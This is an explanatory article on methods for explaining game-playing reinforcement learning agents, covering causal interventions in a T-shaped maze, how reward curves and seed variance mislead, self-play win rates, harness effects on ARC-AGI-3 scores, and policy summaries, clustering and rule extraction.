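# How to find out why a game-playing reinforcement learning agent succeeds

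## What game-playing agents learn, and what would explain their success

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make a sequence of decisions. Whatever the agent acts on is its environment. Researchers often choose a game as the environment because it has fixed rules and a score, and they can run it millions of times. Some of the resulting agents play better than any human. Their designers can usually show that an agent wins, but explaining why is much harder because nobody wrote the rule it plays by. Training produced that rule, which consists of the numerical settings of a neural network, often millions of them.

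### One small game

*Causal Analysis of Agent Behavior for AI Safety* (Déletang, Grau-Moya and colleagues, 2020) uses a T-shaped maze that is simple enough to introduce most of the vocabulary. The agent starts at the bottom of the T, walks up the stem and turns left or right. A pill lies at one of the two ends, and the game finishes when the agent reaches either end. The floor is either grass or sand.

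At each time step the agent receives an observation, here the arrangement of tiles on a grid, and takes an action, which is a move in one of four directions. The environment then supplies a new observation and a reward, a single number; in this maze the reward comes from the pill. A run from start to finish is an episode. The return is the total reward that the agent collects in one episode, and researchers often count later rewards for less by multiplying each one by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, once for every step of delay:

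G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), with a discount factor γ of 0.99, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17. Discounting therefore favours the shorter route, even though the maze has no rule about speed.

The policy is the rule by which the agent turns what it observes into an action. It is usually a neural network that assigns a probability to every available action. A value function estimates the return the agent can expect from a given situation onwards if it keeps to its policy. The value is about 0.86 for a competent agent 15 steps from the pill, and zero for an agent one step from the empty end whose policy will keep it walking that way.

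### How trial and error changes the network

At the start of training, the network's weights (its adjustable numbers, or parameters) are more or less random, and the agent wanders. Sometimes it reaches the pill by chance. The learning algorithm then compares the return that followed each action with the value function's prediction. If the return was higher than predicted, the algorithm changes the weights to make that action slightly more probable after the same observation. If the return was lower, it makes the action slightly less probable. It does this by calculating how a small increase in each weight would alter the action's probability, then moving each weight slightly in the direction that produces the desired change. Over many thousands of episodes, these small changes add up to a policy. Algorithms that work this way are called policy-gradient methods, and Déletang and colleagues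 used one.

A different family of algorithms learns the worth of actions and derives the policy from that. The best-known member is Q-learning, for which Saulières (2025), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, gives the update rule:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

Q(s, a) is the estimated return from taking action a in situation s. After each step, the algorithm moves this estimate a fraction α of the way towards the sum of the reward r just received and the discounted estimate for the best action in the next situation, s′. The agent then plays whichever action has the highest estimate.

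Both procedures strengthen whatever connections between observation and action coincided with a high return during training, and neither refers to pills. If a certain floor always appears when a pill is on the left, then "turn left on this floor" and "turn left when the pill is on the left" earn the same return, so the algorithm has no basis for selecting one over the other.

The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) defines model-free learning as trial-and-error learning that makes no attempt to learn a model of the environment, meaning something that could predict what the environment will do next. The term describes the learning algorithm, so experiments are needed to find out whether a network trained this way still does something like looking ahead.

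An agent learning a two-player game needs an opponent. In self-play, it trains against current or earlier versions of itself, which are always available and roughly suitable in strength. But the agent meets only its own style of play, so a habit that works against its copies may fail against other opponents.

A recurrent network has a memory because it carries some of its internal activity from one time step to the next. Many games require memory because the observation is incomplete. An agent in a maze may receive only the view directly ahead, and the same view of a door can occur in several places. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (Greydanus, Koul and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a ball's speed, which the agent has to work out by combining the current frame with earlier ones. The most common recurrent design in the older literature is the LSTM (long short-term memory).

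### Strategy, information and computation

Someone who asks why an agent succeeds may want to know its strategy, such as the route it takes, the order in which it collects things, or the shots it favours. They may also want to know what information it uses, meaning which features of the present observation or earlier ones affect its choices. Or they may want to know about its computation, meaning how the network turns that information into an action.

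In ordinary language, it is easy to confuse a description of an agent's behavior with an explanation of it. "The agent goes to the pill" may simply describe a route, which a recording is enough to check. It may also mean that the agent uses information about the pill's position to decide where to go. A recording can be consistent with this second claim even if the claim is false.

Saulières reviewed more than 250 papers, found no consensus on how to divide the subject, and sorted methods by whether they explain a whole policy, one stretch of play or a single action. Simmons-Edler, Berg and colleagues (2025), in *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, use a longer list that includes the goals an agent pursues, how far back its memory reaches, how far ahead it plans, how it moves through space and what its internal states encode. The division into strategy, information and computation is coarser.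 It loosely resembles the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis, which *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) summarises as what problem a system solves, how it solves it, and how the solution is physically realised. However, Marr's scheme has no separate place for information, and the question about computation covers both of his lower levels, which *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes are hard to separate in a neural network.

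### Watching an agent and intervening

Déletang and colleagues trained two agents for the T-shaped maze. Agent A trained on only two versions of it, in which one floor type always came with a pill on the left and the other with a pill on the right. Agent B trained on all four combinations of floor and pill. When the researchers ran both agents in mazes with the pairings Agent A had seen, both nearly always reached the pill. A viewer could accurately describe both agents' strategy as walking up the stem and turning to the side where the pill is. Their average returns would not distinguish them either.

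The viewer has observed a correlation. The agent's turn matches the side the pill is on, but it matches the floor equally well, because whoever generates the mazes sets the two together. Correlations often arise this way. For example, two teammates may run forward at the same moment because both are responding to the ball rather than to each other.

An intervention is a deliberate change to one thing, made to see what else changes as a result. Déletang and colleagues decided at random whether to move the pill to the other end of the maze, and left the floor as it was. In a separate run they changed the floor. The probabilities that they estimated were these:

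| What the researchers did | What the agent did | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watched matched mazes, pill on the left | Went left | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Watched matched mazes, pill on the right | Went right | 0.987 | 0.996 |
| Set the pill on the left | Went left | 0.536 | 0.996 |
| Set the pill on the right | Went right | 0.473 | 0.996 |
| Set the floor that had gone with "left" | Went left | 0.996 | 0.515 |
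| Set the floor that had gone with "right" | Went right | 0.987 | 0.497 |

Agent A goes by the floor and agent B by the pill. The usual notation marks the difference between watching and intervening with the word "do". P(left | pill left) is the probability of a left turn in those mazes where the pill happens to lie on the left, and P(left | do(pill left)) is the probability when an experimenter puts it there. Both are averages over the two floors f, with different weights:

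P(left | pill left) = Σ P(left | f, pill left) × P(f | pill left)

P(left | do(pill left)) = Σ P(left | f, pill left) × P(f)

In matched mazes, a pill on the left occurs with only one floor, so the upper sum never includes the other floor. The lower sum weights each floor by its overall share of one half. An agent that used only the floor would score 1 on the upper sum and 0.5 on the lower, and A's scores are close to these, at 0.996 and 0.536.

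The estimates come from 1,000 simulated episodes. The paper gives no confidence intervals, but chance variation in a sample of that size is a few hundredths, far less than the gap between the agents. The result covers only these two networks. Training with a different seed, the number that fixes a run's randomness, would have produced a different agent, which might have behaved differently.

Getting this far also took two interventions. Moving the pill showed that its position hardly affects what agent A does, but not what does affect it. Someone then had to suspect the floor to choose the second intervention. Déletang and colleagues admit that this was easy in such a bare maze and that the relevant feature will often be harder to spot.

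The four mazes show whether agent B uses the pill or the floor to choose its turn, but not how it computes that choice. B's network is recurrent, so it may choose a direction at the first step and store it, or it may read the pill's position again at the junction. Both methods would produce the same turns in all four mazes.

A second maze in the same paper is relevant to this kind of difference. A tile at the start of a wide corridor indicates which end holds the reward, but the agent sees only one tile around itself, so the cue is out of sight by the time it reaches the far end and must choose. One agent had an LSTM layer and the other had no internal memory. The agent without memory still chose the correct end with a probability of 0.990 for one cue and 0.977 for the other. The researchers suspected that it was storing the cue in its position, by walking along the wall on the reward's side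 and staying on that side. To test this, they pushed both agents across to the opposite wall partway through. The agent with the LSTM still reached the correct end with a probability of 0.996, while the other agent's probability fell to 0.107 after one cue and 0.004 after the other. Both agents had followed the same strategy and relied on the same cue, but one stored the cue in its LSTM layer and the other in its position in the corridor. Pushing the agents can't show how the LSTM layer represents the cue.

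### Prediction on new cases

An explanation built from a set of recorded games will fit those games, because they shaped it. Philosophers of science call this accommodation, and contrast it with prediction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) describes predictivism, the view that evidence confirms a theory more strongly if the theory predicted it than if the theory accommodated it. Philosophers dispute how far this holds, and most predictivists accept that accommodated evidence still gives some support. According to the review *State of the field*, the debate is now about whether the evidence was used to build the theory, rather than when the evidence was obtained. Games recorded before an explanation of an agent was formed can therefore still test it, provided that whoever formed it did not use them.

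An explanation of an agent should predict what happens in cases that nobody used to form it. If it explains the agent's strategy, it should predict how the agent will play in games outside the original sample. An explanation of what information the agent uses should predict which changes to the game will alter its choices and which won't, and an explanation of its computation should predict the effect of a change inside the network.

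A new case is of little use if every candidate explanation predicts the same outcome. "It follows the pill" and "it follows the floor" would both predict the agent's behaviour correctly in another thousand matched mazes. The mismatched maze can distinguish them because they predict different behaviour there. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) similarly argue in *Exploratory Not Explanatory* that if a claim about an agent is false, some conceivable experiment or observation should be able to show that. They recommend that researchers state which feature of the game the claim concerns, what the agent has supposedly learned about it, and what behaviour should result.

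Passing a test supports an explanation only over the range of cases the test drew from. Déletang and colleagues trained an agent in a square room where the single reward always lay in the southern part. With the reward there, the agent collected it with a probability of 0.986, and the explanation "it walks to the reward" would have seemed sound after any number of new trials. When the researchers moved the reward, the probability fell to 0.711 in the west, 0.507 in the east, and 0.230 in the north.

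## What a reward curve shows and what it leaves out

Papers on game-playing agents usually support a claim of success with a reward curve, a plot of average return against the amount of training. Sometimes the vertical axis shows a win rate, which is the average return in a game that gives a reward of 1 for a win and 0 for anything else. Researchers make several choices in producing the plot, and each can change the curve's shape.

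### How researchers make the curve

The method that needs the least extra computation is to record the return of every training episode as it finishes. But agents often take some random actions during training to explore, so these returns can understate what the same network would score without the randomness. Many researchers therefore pause training at intervals to run evaluation episodes, from which the agent does not learn. In *PyTAG*, Balla, Long and colleagues (2024) trained agents on a set of tabletop games and evaluated them every 20,000 steps, with five episodes against each opponent. If an agent's true win rate is 0.5, its win rate over five games will typically be off by about 0.22. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 1,024 matches against one fixed opponent, which brings the typical error below 0.02.

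Researchers also decide what counts as a good result. About midway through training, Balla and colleagues' agent for noughts and crosses won around 20% of its games against Monte Carlo tree search, a method that chooses moves by simulating how the game might continue, and lost most of the others. By the end, it drew around 90% and won about 5%. A plot of its win rate would show a decline, but if a draw counts as half a win, as it does in the 2026 paper, its score rises from less than 0.4 to about 0.5.

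The next step is smoothing. Balla and colleagues plotted a running mean over the last 100 episodes. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) divided each training run into 100 equal intervals and averaged the returns within each one, because episodes end at different times in different runs and the raw points don't line up. Smoothing makes a trend easier to see but hides brief failures. If an agent scores nothing in 10 episodes out of 100, the average drops by only a tenth.

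Researchers repeat the training with several seeds and average the runs at each point on the curve, often adding a shaded band to show variation or uncertainty. To compare algorithms, they reduce each run to one score, and the choice of score can change the ranking. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) found that some papers reported the score at the end of training, while others reported the highest score reached at any point. Published figures had put the algorithm CURL ahead of an older one, DER. When Agarwal and colleagues scored DER by CURL's method, DER scored far higher than CURL.

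### What a rising curve establishes

If a reward curve is based on enough episodes and climbs well above its starting level, it shows that the agent's average return rose in this game under these conditions. Establishing this requires no theory of how the agent plays. In Dots and Boxes, for example, Balla and colleagues trained one agent with a reward only for the final result and another with the game's score as the reward. The first won 23% of its games against an opponent that moved at random, and the second won all of them. Neither won any games against the two stronger opponents. These results are good evidence that the choice of reward affected learning and that neither agent had learned to play well.

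### How much depends on the seed

A reward curve averaged over a few runs may look different when someone repeats the experiment. To measure this problem, Agarwal and colleagues trained each of five algorithms 100 times on each of 26 Atari video games. They then drew smaller sets of runs at random to see what a study of that size would have reported. Most earlier studies of this benchmark had used three or five runs. The usual summary, the median over the games, varied so much between small sets that the order of two algorithms could change. Agarwal and colleagues put the number of runs needed closer to 50 to 100, rather than the 20 or 30 commonly thought to be enough.

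"Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" recommends summarizing scores with the interquartile mean, which is the average of the scores left after discarding the lowest quarter and the highest quarter. If eight runs score 0, 0, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11 and 40, the mean is 88/8 = 11, which only one run exceeds. The median is halfway between the fourth and fifth scores, at 9.5. The interquartile mean discards 0, 0, 11 and 40, and is (8 + 9 + 10 + 10)/4 = 9.25. A single extreme run can't move it far, and because it uses more of the data than the median does, it varies less than the median from one set of runs to the next.

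A bootstrap interval indicates how uncertain such a summary is. A computer draws eight scores at random from the eight, putting each one back after drawing it, so some runs appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the summary of this new set, then repeats the process thousands of times. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results. For a benchmark of many games, Agarwal and colleagues use a stratified bootstrap, which resamples the runs separately within each game.

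The method assumes that the observed runs represent all the runs that might have occurred, and with few runs on one game they may not. In the example, about a third of the resampled sets leave out the run that scored 40. Their means average about 7, compared with about 13 for the sets that include it. The interval for the mean therefore depends heavily on one run, and eight runs are too few to show whether such runs occur one time in eight or one time in eighty.

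An interval for the average also doesn't describe how much individual agents differ. With enough runs, its width shrinks towards zero even if a quarter of the agents fail. Tanaka and Mahmood trained 100 agents with PPO, a common policy-gradient method, and another 100 with an algorithm called SAC on each of 59 simulated control tasks, most of which involved moving or balancing a body. In about two-thirds of the cases, the scores departed detectably from a bell curve. Some had a long tail of poor runs and others had two separate peaks. On a task that requires the agent to swing a pendulum upright, 30% of the PPO runs failed, with scores near zero. The mean plus or minus one standard deviation, a popular choice for the shaded band, did not include these runs. The average curve ran between the successful and failed groups and matched no individual agent's curve.

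Tanaka and Mahmood measure spread as the gap between the 5th and 95th percentiles divided by the range of possible or observed scores. On the 21 tasks where every algorithm they compared had some success, the average gap was 29% for PPO, 20% for SAC and 12% for TD-MPC, the steadiest algorithm. They also ran DQN and Rainbow 100 times each on five Atari games and found average gaps of 17% for DQN and 14% for Rainbow. In their experiments with supervised learning, where a network learns from labelled examples, the gap never exceeded 5%. They recommend plotting every run and highlighting the ones at the 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles.

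Readers of an explanation therefore need to know which run the agent came from. In the example of eight runs, an analysis of the agent that scored 40 might reveal little about the other seven, and an analysis of a typical agent would not explain why two runs scored nothing.

### Different strategies with the same return

More runs make the average return more precise, but they don't show how an agent achieved it. Many different sequences of play can produce the same return, and so can agents that follow different cues, as in the T-shaped maze. Teams can also achieve equal returns while cooperating in different ways.

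Curves can also fail to show a change of strategy. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes two teams trained to play hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable boxes and ramps. At each time step, the hiders received 1 point if all of them were out of sight and lost 1 otherwise, and the seekers received the opposite. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders began to build shelters from boxes, and some 75 million episodes later the seekers learned to use ramps to climb in. The hiders then learned to lock the ramps away at the edge of the play area. By 380 million episodes, the seekers had learned to climb onto a box and ride it to the shelter, and the hiders responded by locking every box in advance.

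The hiders' reward kept falling even after they had discovered this last defence. Baker and colleagues think this was probably because teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time to lock all the boxes. Someone who saw only the reward curve would have concluded that the hiders were getting worse, even though they had just learned a new skill. If both teams had improved equally, the curve could have stayed level. Baker and colleagues therefore consider reward an insufficient measure when several agents learn together. Rating systems such as Elo, which estimate strength from match results, detect progress more reliably, but they can't distinguish a new skill from better execution of an old one.

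A flat reward curve does not mean that the policy has stopped changing. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) examined agents trained with variants of Q-learning. Late in training on Atari games, when the score had stopped improving, a single update to the network still changed the preferred action in about 5% of situations. This happened even in Pong, where the agent was arguably playing perfectly. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how this happens. Each update uses a small batch of situations but also changes the network's outputs for situations outside the batch.

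A network can change its preferred action without changing its strategy. Many of the switches may be between actions with nearly equal estimated values, where the choice hardly matters. Schaul and colleagues ruled out the simplest version of this explanation, in which the network merely alternates between buttons that do the same thing. Their result means that two networks saved a few updates apart, with the same reward on the curve, can act differently in some situations, so an analysis of one needs checking before anyone applies it to the other.

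### Win rates in self-play

If an agent plays an exact copy of itself, with the starting positions assigned at random, each side is equally likely to win. The agent's average score is therefore one half, counting a draw as half a win, whether it is a beginner or an expert. In practice the opponent is usually a slightly older version, but the result is similar. Balla and colleagues found that the win rate during self-play stayed close to 50% in most of their games and gave little indication of progress. In noughts and crosses it fell almost to zero, because competent players draw.

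Their evaluations against outside opponents showed a difference in the agents' progress that self-play win rates did not. In the card game Exploding Kittens, the self-play win rate stayed near one half, and the agent also showed no visible improvement against tree search, which it beat about 30% of the time. In the board game Stratego, the self-play win rate fluctuated widely, but the agent soon won consistently against the outside opponents and finished with win rates between 88% and 95%.

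Another solution is to keep old versions of the agent and test the latest network against them. *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay* (2026) tracks a Go agent's progress using a pool of its past networks. The pool needs to include more than the most recent versions because, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) points out, self-play can cycle, with agents forgetting how to beat their own earlier versions. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that moves from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock beats its immediate predecessor every time and gets no better. A pool that held all three would expose this. It would still contain only opponents from one training run, so it can't replace outside opponents.

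### Situations the curve does not cover

A reward curve shows an agent's returns only on the levels, starting positions and opponents that the researchers used. *Investigating Generalisation in Continuous Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) compares a simulated walker's training return with its performance under altered test conditions. The two rose together at first, then diverged as the agent overfitted to its training conditions. The paper concludes that choosing the agent or algorithm with the best training return will often mean choosing the least robust one. Training on more varied levels helps, but *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) found that agents trained on fewer than 4,000 levels of the platform game CoinRun still did substantially worse on new levels than on familiar ones.

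Reward also depends on the opponent. In an earlier experiment, Balla and colleagues trained agents for noughts and crosses directly against two weak opponents. These agents won at least 96% of their games, but their policies did poorly against tree search.

### Scores that depend on software around the model

Some agents now consist of a large language model and a harness, the software that passes the game to the model, returns its moves and determines what it can remember between them. The score of such an agent measures the model and harness together. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, scored partly on how many actions a player needs compared with people. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, gives two headline results for the model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

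The lower score came from ARC Prize's Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models and lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves, and condenses long histories so that they still fit in its memory. The two headline runs used different amounts of reasoning as well, but ARC Prize tested both harnesses at every setting:

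| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Changing the harness raised the score by more than 35 percentage points at every setting. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. With the official harness, the model lost its reasoning after each action and had to work out the game again, and eventually it could no longer see its oldest moves. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the history raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra support the general point.

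Astra's two scores measure different things, and neither is the true one. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models under equal conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model performs with the memory features its developer designed for it. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including its own, mixed the two by comparing Astra's 99.9% from the Provider Adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness. Much of that difference could be due to the harness. An explanation of Astra's 99.9% would have to include what the harness preserves between moves.

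### Whether a high score is enough in a simple game

One could reasonably object that these problems arise only in complicated games, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues partly agree. In an April 2026 article, they write that if an agent scores well at Pong, one can safely infer that it can return the ball consistently. They contrast Pong with richer environments such as their own foraging game, ForageWorld, where many strategies earn a good enough reward.

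In Pong, a player who misses the ball loses a point, so an agent that concedes no points must have returned every ball that came to it. When the rules tie the score this closely to one accomplishment, a high score shows that the agent achieved it, at least in the games played.

A reward curve does not show what information the agent uses. The agent's paddle could reach the right place because the network tracks the ball, or because it tracks something that moves with the ball, such as the opponent's paddle. This ambiguity can arise even in simple environments, as it did in the T-shaped maze.

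## Describing how an agent plays: events, clusters, rules and summaries

In games richer than Pong, an analyst can learn a good deal about an agent's strategy by studying recordings of its play, which list the game state and the agent's action at every time step. Some methods also use the agent's value estimates, but none requires changing the game or the network, so an analyst can apply them to recordings that someone else has made.

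### Counting events and plotting paths

The simplest way to describe how an agent plays is to count events. The analyst lists the events, defines each one precisely enough for a program to detect it, and runs the program over recordings of the games. Sequeira, Elenius and colleagues (2022), in *A Framework for Understanding and Visualizing Strategies of RL Agents*, did this for a combat scenario in the strategy game StarCraft II. The player must destroy an enemy command centre and can first capture other buildings to gain reinforcements. The best of these is the Starport, which supplies aircraft that the enemy can't shoot down. A trained agent, a script with six hand-written rules, and a player that chose actions at random each played 1,000 games.

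| Event | Script | Trained agent | Random player |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroyed the command centre | 52% of games | 13% | 4% |
| Captured the Starport, when present | 31% of games | 25% | 6% |
| Lost all its units | 19% of games | 24% | 63% |
| Ran out of time | 29% of games | 64% | 34% |
| Advanced on the command centre | 8% of time steps | 28% | 14% |

The trained agent has a low success rate, and the other counts show where it fails. It captures the Starport nearly as often as the script does, but seldom goes on to destroy the command centre. Most of its games run out of time while some of its army is still alive.

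The random player advances on the command centre 14% of the time without any strategy, so the trained agent's 28% in the last row is less impressive than it looks. The definition of advancing is also loose, because a group counts if it moves within about 66 degrees of the direct line to its target. Units heading for some other building can easily meet that condition.

A trajectory plot shows where things happened. Sequeira and colleagues drew many games on one map, using colour to show the average time at which units occupied each spot and opacity to show how often they occupied it. The script's units followed narrow routes, while the random player's spread over most of the map. The average times can mislead, because a spot that units crossed early in some games and late in others gets the colour for the middle of the game.

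### Choosing clips to watch

Watching whole games takes a long time, so researchers have developed policy summaries, which are short sets of clips that a program selects. Sequeira and Gervasio (2020), in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, build on a system by Amir and Amir that scores the importance of each situation s as

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

A program can summarize an agent's play by scoring the situation at every step, keeping the situations with the highest scores, and cutting a clip around each one. The score is the gap between the agent's estimates for its best and worst actions. In Amir and Amir's experiment with Pac-Man, these clips helped people judge which of three agents played better.

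A large gap means that a wrong action would lose a lot of reward, but the gap can be small when the agent chooses its course. Take a T-shaped maze with arms three steps long, a pill worth 1 at the end of one arm, nothing at the end of the other, and a discount factor of 0.99. At the junction, the correct turn is worth 0.99³ = 0.970. The wrong turn is worth 0.99⁵ = 0.951, because Q is calculated as if the agent plays as well as possible afterwards, which here means turning back. The gap is only 0.019. One step from the empty end, where the next step could end the game with no reward, the gap is 0.951. A summary based on importance would therefore probably leave out the turn at the junction, the decision an analyst would most want to see.

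Errors in the agent's estimates also affect the score. If the agent hasn't learned that a situation is dangerous, its estimates for the actions there may be nearly equal. Many policy-gradient agents estimate one value for each situation instead of one for each action, so an analyst would have to estimate the action values separately.

Sequeira and Gervasio propose a wider set of selection rules, which they call interestingness elements:

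| Selection rule | What the program calculates | What the clips show |
|---|---|---|
| Importance (Amir and Amir) | Gap between the best and worst action values | Moments when a mistake would be costly |
| Frequency | How often the agent met a situation | Routine play, or rare situations |
| Execution certainty | How evenly the agent spread its choices among the actions | Consistent play, or hesitation |
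| Transition value | Whether a situation's value is at least as high, or as low, as that of every situation seen to follow it | Successes, or trouble |
| Sequence | The likeliest path from a low-value situation to a high-value one | How the agent gets out of trouble |

The program measures execution certainty by calculating −Σ p(a) ln p(a) / ln N, where p(a) is the share of occasions on which the agent took action a, and N is the number of actions. The result is 0 if the agent always did the same thing and 1 if it took all actions equally often. With four actions and shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, it is 0.68.

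Sequeira and Gervasio tested the elements with the game Frogger, in which the player guides frogs across a road and then a river. They built a well-tuned agent, a far-sighted agent that noticed cars too early and became overcautious, and an agent with a penalty of 10,000 for drowning, twice the reward for getting a frog across. In 2,000 test games, the agent with the drowning penalty never drowned, but it also failed to finish the first level. It lost 3,604 lives to cars and 2,396 by running out of moves.

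The researchers analysed answers from 77 people, who watched clips selected in different ways and believed that the players were human. Among other things, these people judged where each player spent its time, and the researchers scored their answers from 0 for a perfect match with the truth to 1 for the greatest possible mismatch. For the far-sighted agent, answers were much more accurate after clips of uncertain situations (0.04) than after clips of high-value situations (0.70). For the well-tuned agent, clips of high-value situations worked better (0.09, against 0.37 for uncertain situations). A mixture with one clip of each type scored between 0.11 and 0.22 for all three agents, which makes it a safer choice for an agent that nobody understands yet.

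The researchers also asked where each player needed practice. For the agent with the drowning penalty, the mismatch was at least 0.44 with every method of selecting clips. This may be partly because they defined the right answer as the place where the agent lost lives, not counting those it lost by running out of moves. Someone who saw a frog avoid the river could reasonably say that it needed practice there.

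### Sorting games into clusters

Clustering sorts recorded games into groups when the analyst has no list of strategies to look for. A program converts each game into a list of numbers so that it can measure how similar two games are, then groups similar games. The analyst watches examples from each group and names the group.

Sequeira and colleagues described each game with more than 4,000 numbers. Some record which conditions held and how early, and others record how closely one kind of action followed another. Their program repeatedly merged the most similar groups of games, and they stopped at four groups based on a standard measure of how distinct the groups were. The trained agent's 900 games split into groups of 535, 205, 158 and 2. The researchers used the replays to describe the largest group as games in which the agent tried to capture a building and then wandered around the middle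 of the map. In the group of 158, it captured the Starport and destroyed the command centre with the aircraft.

Whether a map had a Starport was decided at random before the game began, and it affects which group the game falls into. Some boundaries between groups may therefore reflect differences between maps more than differences in strategy.

With several agents, an analyst may want to describe the team's play and each member's part in it. Omidshafiei, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Rewards*, use a hierarchical model for this. It assigns each recorded game τ a joint code z, which is a short list of numbers for the whole team's behaviour, and an individual code zᵢ for each agent i. Networks called encoders read the recording and propose these codes. Another network receives the current state s and one agent's code, and predicts that agent's action aᵢ. Training adjusts all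 the networks to increase

Σ log π(aᵢ | s, zᵢ) − β [ Σ KL( q(zᵢ | τ) ‖ p(zᵢ | z) ) + KL( q(z | τ) ‖ p(z) ) ]

The first term is high when the codes let the model predict the recorded actions accurately. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The first KL term compares the individual code that the encoder outputs with the one that the model predicts from the joint code, which ties the two levels together. The second keeps the joint codes close to a mixture of several bell curves, which encourages them to form clusters. β sets the weight of these two penalties. The model is called variational because the encoders output a range of probable codes for each game instead of a single one, and training maximises a lower bound on the probability of the recorded play. The model needs no rewards and no access to the agents' networks.

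One test was a game for two agents with two marked regions, A and B. Both agents earn a reward when both are in A or when one is in each region. They earn nothing if both are in B or if either is outside the regions. Across 50 training runs, each agent learned to go to A in some runs and to B in others, so four combinations were possible. The joint codes formed three main clusters, one for each rewarded combination.

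The codes can also reveal changepoints, the moments in training when behaviour changes. In one run, the pair settled on a single pattern. In another, the pair switched repeatedly between two joint patterns, and the individual codes showed that only one agent was changing. All three successful patterns earn the same reward, so these switches might barely show on a reward curve.

Omidshafiei and colleagues then analysed the hide-and-seek agents that Baker and colleagues had trained at OpenAI. They recorded 100 games from each of four saved versions, which OpenAI's researchers had labelled "running and chasing", "fort building", "ramp use" and "ramp defense". They mixed the games and trained the model without the labels. When they coloured the resulting plot by label, the clusters corresponded well to the four versions, both for the team and for individual agents. Fort building appeared slightly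 closer to ramp defence than ramp use did, although ramp use came between them in training. Omidshafiei and colleagues suggest this is because seekers struggle to reach the hiders in both fort building and ramp defence.

This result is good evidence that the four versions play differently and that the model can tell them apart. But every game got the label of the saved network that played it, so a game labelled "ramp use" may not include any ramp use. The model could also have separated the versions by some other consistent difference, such as how the agents move.

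### Writing a strategy as rules

A cluster still needs a description, and a rule is more precise than a name. Sequeira and colleagues wrote theirs in temporal logic, a notation for statements about order and duration. F(x) means that x is true at some point from now on, G(x) that it is true at every step, and X(x) that it is true at the next step. Agents seldom do anything without exception, so the researchers added a version of G that allows some exceptions. One of their templates is

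F( C AND X( G[0, d; r](A) ) )

This means that at some point condition C holds, and over about the next d steps the agent does A at least a fraction r of the time. A program fills in the template with every available condition and action. It scores each formula by comparing p, the share of the agent's games in which the formula is true, with q, its share for a random player:

D = p ln(p / q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p) / (1 − q))

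The program discards formulas with p below q. A formula scores 0.37 if it is true in 90% of the agent's games and 50% of the random player's games. One that is true in 99% and 97% scores only 0.009, because it describes almost any play.

To check the method, the researchers applied it to the script, whose rules they knew. The formulas matched those rules well. In games with an open path, for instance, the formulas included attacking the command centre when it had no defenders. However, the researchers had chosen the features partly with the script in mind, so the features needed to describe its rules were available. Nobody can guarantee that the chosen features will include the ones needed to describe a trained agent.

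Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, produce a logic program instead. The input is a set of recorded states and actions, plus a vocabulary of conditions that the researchers define. One of their examples is a simulated car that crosses a junction and can slow down, keep its speed or accelerate. A rule in this form might be

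slower :- crossing(X), close(X, 20)

meaning "slow down if some vehicle X is crossing and is within a distance of 20". For each recorded step, the learning system treats the agent's action as one that the rules should produce and all other actions as ones they should not. It then searches for the shortest set of rules that fits. The rules learned for the car showed that its speed depended mainly on its distance from crossing vehicles. A program like this is executable, so an analyst can give it a new situation and see which action follows.

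### Fidelity and the decisions that matter

Fidelity measures how closely a set of rules reproduces an agent's choices. In its simplest form, it is the fraction of recorded steps at which the rules give the action that the agent chose.

A high fidelity score can hide a serious failure, because important actions are often rare. In the foraging game ForageWorld, skilled agents eat about once every 95 steps. A set of rules that copied every other action but left out eating would have a fidelity of about 99%, and a player that followed it would starve.

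Calculating fidelity separately for each action would expose this problem, since the figure for eating would be zero. Veronese and colleagues use a measure of this kind, the activation rate, which is the share of the times the agent took an action that the rules produced it too. But the rule "always accelerate" would have a perfect activation rate for accelerating, so a reader also needs to know how often the rules produce an action that the agent didn't take.

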